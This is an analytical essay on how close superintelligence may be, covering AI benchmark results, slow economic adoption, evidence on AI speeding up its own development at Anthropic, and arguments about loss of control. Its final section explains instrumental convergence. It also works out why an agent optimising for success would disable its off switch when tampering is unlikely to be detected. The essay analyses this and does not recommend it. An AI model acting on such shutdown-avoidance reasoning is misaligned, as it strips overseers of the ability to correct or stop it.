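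Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. The perfect score came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The standard scores are better evidence of how well a model can handle a new situation on its own, because whoever adapts the setup may be supplying some of the skill. Still, a rise from under 1% to over 70% in eight months is hard to reconcile with the view that these models cannot reason about anything new. Developers may have trained their models on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, which would make the test more familiar than intended. The games also give immediate feedback on every move, as Lean does on a proof, so the scores may not show how well models would do without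 such feedback.

### Where a ceiling could still be

The evidence refutes the claims that language models cannot do mathematics or plan, that errors must ruin any long piece of work, and that progress would stop when larger models brought smaller gains. It does not refute LeCun's claim about physical skill. His slides appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa. Narayanan called it "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay, but robots still cannot do most housework. A lasting weakness in physical skill would matter a great deal to the economy, but it would not rule out superintelligence, which requires only skill at cognitive tasks.

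A more serious gap is that language models can't learn on the job. A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and LeCun objects that it has no lasting memory of its experience. An agent can keep notes and reread them, which works for facts such as a customer's address, but less well for the judgement an employee develops over years at one firm. Developers could retrain a model on each customer's work, but whether that would be enough is an open question.

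The remaining gap is in fields where checking is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof at each attempt. In 500 attempts, it has an over 99% chance of finding at least one, and Lean, a proof checker, will identify it. A model with the same 1% chance of designing a good business strategy would produce about five good ones in 500 attempts, but finding them among the bad ones would be expensive. A checker can turn a model that is usually wrong into a system that is nearly always right, so a famous proof is weak evidence of how well the same model would do without a checker.

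Even in mathematics, a checker guarantees only that a proof matches the statement it was given. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that on Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents attack open problems, some agents have produced valid proofs of questions that somebody had mistranslated into Lean. Progress in physics has to wait for experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens seeking a realistic quantum theory of gravity without success, though no physicist has found one either. Readers disagree about what makes prose good, and thezvi still finds models "remarkably bad" at writing it in the same weekly post that reports the VP and VNP result.

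But AI can be strong in a field that has no proof checker. Persuasion has none, and AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters, perhaps because developers have an enormous number of human reactions to train on. Slow or expensive checking is therefore a reason to expect slower progress in a field, but so far nobody has shown that it sets a limit.

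## From test scores to paid work and economic change

A model can do well on tests but be of little use at work, and a tool that works well for some firms can take decades to change an economy. These are Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for treating AI as a normal technology. They expect the economy to change slowly even if language models keep improving fast, so their argument does not depend on a limit to how good the models can get.

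### Four stages, each with a speed limit

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) divides the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages, using software as the example. He and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that each stage has its own speed limit.

| Stage | In software | What limits its speed |
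|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at code | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Products | Companies build coding agents on top of the models | A product has to work safely in real conditions, where errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which ways of using agents produce dependable code | People need time to learn, and institutions are cautious where mistakes do serious harm |
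| Adaptation | Firms might write their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, training and laws have to change |

Narayanan admits that the example of adaptation is speculation. He expects the adaptation stage to take decades and says it has not really started even in software, where people adopted agents early.

Narayanan's main precedent is electricity. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, which drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and left the rest of the factory alone, which did not work. The benefits came when they realised that electricity could deliver power anywhere in the building, so they could lay out the factory around an assembly line. This change also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws, and it took 40 years. He thinks that people who expect AI agents to be "drop-in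 replacements" for employees are repeating the owners' mistake.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI is much easier to adopt than electricity was, because people can consult it like a colleague without waiting for their employer to reorganise. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that such figures count people who hardly use the technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. All these figures are now old and concern early adoption. A doctor can check a treatment plan with a chatbot without the hospital changing how it works.

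The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took so long. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, while driving has taken over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to safety, which limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from AI's need for far more data than people, a need that may not last. That is a good explanation of slow learning, but it doesn't address the time needed to prove that a car is safe. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, even a system that learned quickly would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it is no worse.

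### What a test score measures

Construct validity is how well a test measures what people take it to measure. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan gives the example of AI passing the bar exam, and remarks that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. The exam works reasonably well for people because someone who can pass it has usually also learned to read a long file and notice what is missing. A model may have learned the answers without those skills, so the same score is weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

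This objection mostly doesn't apply to the mathematics of 2026, because mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for its own sake, not as a sign of some other ability.

Reliability is a separate problem, because an agent may be able to do a task without being able to do it every time. Suppose that it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

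chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of succeeding every time = p^k

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of five successes in a row. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one success, while an airline that lets an agent change passengers' bookings needs nearly every change to be correct. This is one reason AI could transform mathematics before it could run a call centre.

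*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) tested a range of models and found that their reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy. On one set of tasks, reliability had barely improved, even among the latest models. Many models still gave different results when someone reworded the request, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Today's agents may well be more reliable than those tested.

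An agent's consistency affects how useful it is, even when its average success rate stays the same. If an agent always succeeds at seven kinds of task in ten and always fails at the other three, users soon learn which tasks to give it. If it instead fails three times in ten at every kind of task, they have to check all its work.

### The Remote Labor Index

One way to improve construct validity is to test AI on work that people do for money. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the job, and a professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The costs the professionals gave averaged $633.

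An agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if it is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six out of 230. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, or about 95 projects. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Few measures of real work have changed so much in 13 months, and the change is hard to explain as models getting better at taking tests.

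The work in the index still differs from ordinary employment. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people and projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Both exclusions probably raise AI's score, since most jobs involve plenty of conversation and delayed results. But the index contains relatively little programming and writing, which language models do best, so the score may understate how much AI can do in those fields.

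### When trying AI first begins to pay

A rising success rate can be worth nothing to a client for a long time. Suppose that a project costs $1,000 to do by hand, and that checking an AI's attempt costs $200. If the attempt fails, the client pays a person to do the whole job. Ignoring the cost of the AI itself,

average cost of trying AI first = $200 + (1 − success rate) × $1,000

| AI system | Success rate | Average cost |
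|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% | $1,175 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | $1,021 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | $990 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $787 |

The client breaks even when the AI's success rate is 20%, which is the cost of checking its work divided by the cost of doing the job by hand. Below that rate the client does better to ignore the AI, so progress from 2.5% to 20% saves nothing. Progress from 20% to 41.3% saves $213 a project. Client spending would therefore show no effect for months and then a sudden one, although the AI had been improving throughout.

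If checking cost $500 instead, the client would need a success rate of 50%, and even Fable 5.2 would not be worth trying. Businesses will therefore probably adopt AI first where checking is cheap. The example also assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless. In practice, some bad work would get through, some failures would be easy to repair, and clients would learn which projects to give to AI. This would make the change more gradual, but the basic pattern would remain.

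### More code, but not much more software

Software should be one of the first industries to show an economic effect from AI, since programmers adopted it early and can test much of their work automatically. Software output is also easy to count. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted).

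*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues.

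Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and kept rising with practice. The company took ten months to reach the target. Under the strictest controls the gain was about 50%, so AI may not account for the whole doubling. The average pull request got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. But the company had not limited spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an average. AI hardly helped with older parts of the code.

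With the extra code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more of the code than people were. Such tools may not relieve the pressure on reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, those who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up.

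In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

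Customers used hardly any of the additional software. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps increased in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any. The researchers could not observe software that companies write for themselves, where AI may help most.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort later on. A simplified version with equal weights shows how much this matters. If code and human effort both start at 1,

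output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Better AI coding can't raise output beyond that limit as long as people do the later work at their old pace, but the limit no longer applies if AI takes over that work too.

In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer attributes the problem to ways of working that predate AI. Demirer thinks firms should use smaller teams and move people to the later stages. That fits Narayanan's account of the electric factory, although reorganising a team of programmers should take much less than 40 years.

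### Jobs, revenue and productivity

The evidence from the labour market is more ambiguous. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off.

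AI is only one possible cause. The report acknowledges that employers hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic and that higher interest rates have since discouraged hiring. The fall also began in the spring of 2023, when chatbots were new and agents could do very little, so AI is unlikely to explain the early part of it. Job advertisements provide better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and almost unchanged across the wider economy. Even the drop in those industries is small for a technology that is said to be able to replace junior staff.

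AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than any other figure here. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The AI Futures Project suggests that what people will pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. Revenue is a good measure of demand, and these figures make it hard to argue that AI is useless. But firms also pay for tools before they know how to use them well, and $17 billion a quarter is still well under 1% of US output alone.

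If AI were already transforming the economy, workers would be producing much more per hour. American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures fluctuate a great deal. Over the full year it grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Productivity growth has therefore sped up, but the improvement began before the first popular chatbots, and the past year was no better than the average since 2019. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies.

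### Whether AI could clear its own path

The AI Futures Project does not dispute that hospitals and old companies adopt technology slowly. It argues that the most aggressive users matter more than the most cautious ones, and that AI companies are the most aggressive of all. They know how to use their own models and face little regulation. In its scenario, they use AI to speed up AI research until they have a superintelligence, which helps overcome the remaining obstacles to adoption, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

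This argument is more convincing for some obstacles than for others. A sufficiently capable AI could review code, rewrite a firm's procedures and train its staff, so it could remove many of the bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues measured. According to *Level Up!*, the software company StrongDM already instructs its agents that people must not review code. Other obstacles require time or permission. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years would still take five years if an AI designed it. An AI might reduce the number of trials by choosing better drugs, but it could shorten the approval process only if officials agreed. It could lobby them only if people allowed it to or could not stop it.

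In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it cannot overcome them just by improving its own design. They said then that their thesis held even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan is more cautious in his 2026 keynote, where he calls their framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still maintains that no laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be true, but a superintelligence could be dangerous long before it had taken most people's jobs.

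Slow adoption also gives little protection against people who want to do harm with AI. Kara Sprague, chief executive of the security company HackerOne, says in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers will press the advantage in 2026* (2025) that attackers gained the advantage in 2025, largely because they do not face the governance processes and testing that slow many defenders down. A hospital might take a year to approve a new security tool, while a criminal can try a new model on the day of its release, so slow adoption by defenders increases the danger.

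The economic evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion, but it is weak evidence about how close superintelligence is. Modest productivity growth in 2026 would be expected if superintelligence were decades away. It would be nearly as likely if the AI Futures Project were right, since in its scenario the laboratories change before everyone else. Suppose growth this modest had a 90% chance if superintelligence were distant and an 80% chance if it were near. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should then lower the probability that it is near only from 50% to about 47%.

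The Remote Labor Index is more informative on that question, because AI can improve at freelance projects before any firm reorganises. Scores rose from near 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Had they stayed near 2.5% while models solved famous problems in mathematics, that would have strongly suggested that AI's abilities did not carry over to ordinary work. However, the projects AI cannot yet do may be much harder than the ones it can.

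## Whether AI can speed up its own development

The AI Futures Project's answer to slow adoption assumes that AI companies can use their own models to build better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good described a similar idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

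Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and complain that people now use it inconsistently. On the loosest definition, a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, as computers do when engineers use them to design chips. On the strictest, AI has to do all the work of building its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "closing the loop" and places it at an unspecified date in the future.

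AI could accelerate research substantially before it can do all of it. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking this possibility.

### When each gain brings the next one sooner

Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises, because even if a machine can design a better machine, the next improvement may be much harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers as ideas became harder to find. AI that helps with research counteracts this, since each improvement to the AI also makes it a better researcher. Progress accelerates only if this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

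Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. Better methods cut the cost of matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, progress accelerates when

a + (b × c) > 1

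Here a is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements changes when efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside help from AI. It is well below 1 in the industries economists have studied. The other two terms describe AI's help, where b is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency raises AI's capabilities, and c is the percentage by which a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of new improvements.

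Suppose that efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time. The later doublings then take this many months:

| a + (b × c) | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

If b × c is above zero, AI contributes to its own improvement in all three rows, but that improvement accelerates only in the last one. If the sum stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite in under eight years. That is impossible, so the sum would have to fall at some point. We can't work out from the mathematics how soon it would fall, and even a few years of the growth in the last row could change AI a great deal.

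Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase needed. The 9% figure is based on engineers' reports about their own work, so it may be too high, but it has been rising.

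### The need for compute

AI research needs experiments as well as the thinking that Good described. Suppose that AI systems come up with 1,000 ideas for a better training method, and their company has enough chips to test ten a day. Testing them all would take 100 days, and producing ideas faster would only add to the number waiting. Better judgement would help by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tested them, and so would methods that let each test use less computing power.

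Companies also need compute to train the final model and to run the AI systems that do the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, improvements in algorithms have historically depended on growing amounts of compute, and a shortage of electricity or capital could slow that growth. Better AI also earns more money, which buys more chips, but this second feedback loop is slower than the first because it requires building data centres.

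Even a fast feedback loop might stop at something like a Superhuman AI Researcher, because AI could become extremely good at the narrow tasks that make training more efficient while improving much less at law, medicine or management.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR is a Berkeley non-profit funded by donations. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

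From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's records of training, compute and staffing, along with the benchmark scores of its unreleased models. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking all the evidence together, the researchers judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but said they would not be surprised if the true multiple was nearer 1.3 or 3.

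Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Someone who looked only at public models might reasonably have concluded that less had changed.

METR estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, without AI's extra help, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. Other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

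Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses one rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have built a much larger model, which brought forward abilities that would otherwise have come later. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests it was about five times as large. A jump like that would be hard to repeat. But METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which makes this explanation much less likely.

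Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures across the field, and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. People invented that technique, so the acceleration would not be a case of AI improving itself. However, reasoning models appeared in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they cannot easily explain why progress sped up again after October 2025, although some other human discovery might.

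METR saw no significant obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its researchers are not confident about this because their view of the possible obstacles changed several times as they learned more. They also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions.

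### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of possible obstacles, according to thezvi, so outsiders can't check the part of the study most informative about the future. McCandlish argues that helping other companies go faster would have made the risks worse, which is a reasonable concern if the findings are right. METR acknowledges that even its own researchers, who saw the evidence, disagreed about how to interpret it.

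KSL reports that METR found Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress was accelerating. A company that wanted to exaggerate its progress would more likely have overstated the acceleration.

The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that a computer or a language model can grade such tasks automatically, and that "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have improved as quickly. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would still reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

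A third problem is that 1.9 is a ratio, so it depends on the earlier pace as much as the present one. METR suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 30% faster than that, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

Some errors could also make the estimate too low. A few growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore seems about right. A speed-up near 1.3 would be useful to Anthropic but not especially alarming, while one near 3 would mean the company had made three years' progress in one.

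### How twelvefold gains can double the pace

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, with a weaker model, their average estimate was about half that.

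METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Newer models speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but that does not make people better at estimating the speedup.

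According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic found AI as useful as having all its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. Redwood's author considered that very unlikely. A twelvefold gain in the same sense would be even harder to believe.

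But a twelvefold gain for individuals would not make the company 12 times as fast in any case. The reason is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to explain why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

With a hundredfold speed-up, the results are:

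| Share of the work sped up 100 times | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 2 times |
| 80% | About 4.8 times |
| 95% | About 17 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Suppose AI makes Anthropic's staff 12 times as fast at tasks that take up 55% of the time needed to build a better model. The other 45%, which might be waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50), so the company's pace roughly doubles. If AI made the staff a thousand times as fast at the same tasks, the pace would still be only about 2.2 times the original.

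The two figures also use different baselines. The staff compared themselves with people who had no AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, when the staff already had chatbots and some early coding agents. Part of the twelvefold gain, if it is real, was therefore already in METR's baseline.

Amdahl's law can underestimate how much AI speeds up work, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mixture of tasks. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if coding had taken half of an engineer's time, and every project needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the number of projects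 and the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that engineers changed how they worked, for instance by testing several ideas instead of thinking longer about one. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

The table also suggests that the last tasks to be automated could matter most. If a company increased the share of its work that is sped up from 50% to 80%, its pace would rise from about 2 times the original to about 5. An increase from 95% to 100% would raise its pace from 17 times the original to 100. Slow progress while people still do some of the work is therefore weak evidence that progress would stay slow once all of it is automated.

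### Two rejected papers

The work that people still do includes deciding which questions to ask, what evidence would answer them and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this too. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave an agent each paper's main question, and the original authors graded the paper it wrote as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

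Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running language models, additional credit for experiments, and full access to the web. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the best model the researchers had tried. They did all the engineering without help, but neither made substantial progress on its question. The reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

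From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets.
- They responded to criticism without imagination. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, and never once recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly added caveats.
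- They did not retreat from dead ends. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.
- They had little sense of their resources, and finished with hours to spare and more than half of their language-model credit unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions, including strict limits on the length of the paper.

Six days was a demanding deadline, since the original authors had worked on these questions for months. But the agents stopped early with papers that did not meet their own standards, so more time might not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one company's model.

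Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped lead the study, write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, and that this could influence how they conduct the research. They recruited some collaborators who do not share their views and published the resulting disagreements. For example, the team could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early ideas.

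Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the papers accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. But almost any reviewer would be troubled by a paper that exceeds the page limit and draws conclusions that don't follow from its evidence. A bigger limitation is that the models are now out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan follow-up experiments on more papers with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

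### Do the two studies conflict?

The results are compatible because METR studied people working with AI, while Kirgis and colleagues studied agents working alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that it would soon do more by itself. A researcher at Anthropic can notice that an agent is pursuing a bad idea and stop it, but nobody did that for the agents in the shadow evaluations.

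Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making models cheaper to run, but they do not think this will lead to explosive progress more generally. METR sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Both positions are reasonable because, under Amdahl's law, the possible speedup depends on how much of the work is research judgement, and neither study measured that share. If judgement takes up only 5% of the work, a few good researchers could direct thousands of agents, and the pace could rise up to twentyfold before their judgement became the limit. If it takes up half, the pace could at most double. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that agents' poor judgement may not hold back AI progress at all.

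Repeating METR's study in late 2027 with the same index would not settle the question, because both sides expect fast progress on tasks that are easy to check. Shadow evaluations on a few dozen new papers would be more informative, especially if reviewers did not know which papers were written by humans and which by AI. If reviewers still rejected nearly all the agents' papers while benchmark scores rose sharply, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look much stronger. If they accepted agents' papers about as often as human ones, research judgement would no longer be a good reason to expect slow progress, and compute would be the main remaining obstacle.

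AI companies could provide a more direct measurement by publishing the share of their technical advances that AI produced, one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues want from them. A rising share, together with faster progress per unit of compute on open-ended tasks, would be strong evidence that the feedback loop was becoming self-sustaining. A company could report both numbers without revealing how the advances worked.

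## Whether humans could keep control

Faster AI research would be much less worrying if people could reliably control whatever it produced. Nick Bostrom laid the foundations of the best-known argument that they could not in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, built on them in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, at least for a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods. The argument has four premises:

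1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
2. Most goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. A system much more capable than humans would win a conflict with them.

In this argument, a system's goal is the outcome its behaviour reliably steers towards. A chess engine's goal is to win, although it presumably feels nothing about winning. None of the four premises is about sentience, although The Dossier, an opinion newsletter, accuses people who fear a loss of control of believing in sentient machines.

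### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would help it make more paperclips but would not give it a reason to prefer anything else, because intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal.

Some people expect a more intelligent machine to be wiser too. The podcaster Liron Shapira debated this with Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. If there are moral truths that any rational being would eventually discover, a superintelligence should discover them. But it might not act on them, just as many intelligent criminals know that what they do is wrong and do it anyway.

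A better objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible, and we need to know what is likely. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of human concerns, and then on human judgements of good behaviour, so they are not picking goals at random. Bostrom can accept this. His thesis establishes only that intelligence alone will not make an AI safe, so the argument depends heavily on what training does.

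### Resources and shutdown

Bostrom's second idea, instrumental convergence, is that certain steps help with almost any goal. An AI with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of making paperclips would both benefit from more computers and money, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that can't fetch coffee once it is off.

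Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task if nobody interferes, and a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 81%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%, so an agent optimising only for success would have an incentive to do it, whatever the task. Developers could penalise tampering, but a penalty as large as the reward for success would not deter the agent if the chance of detection was below 9%.

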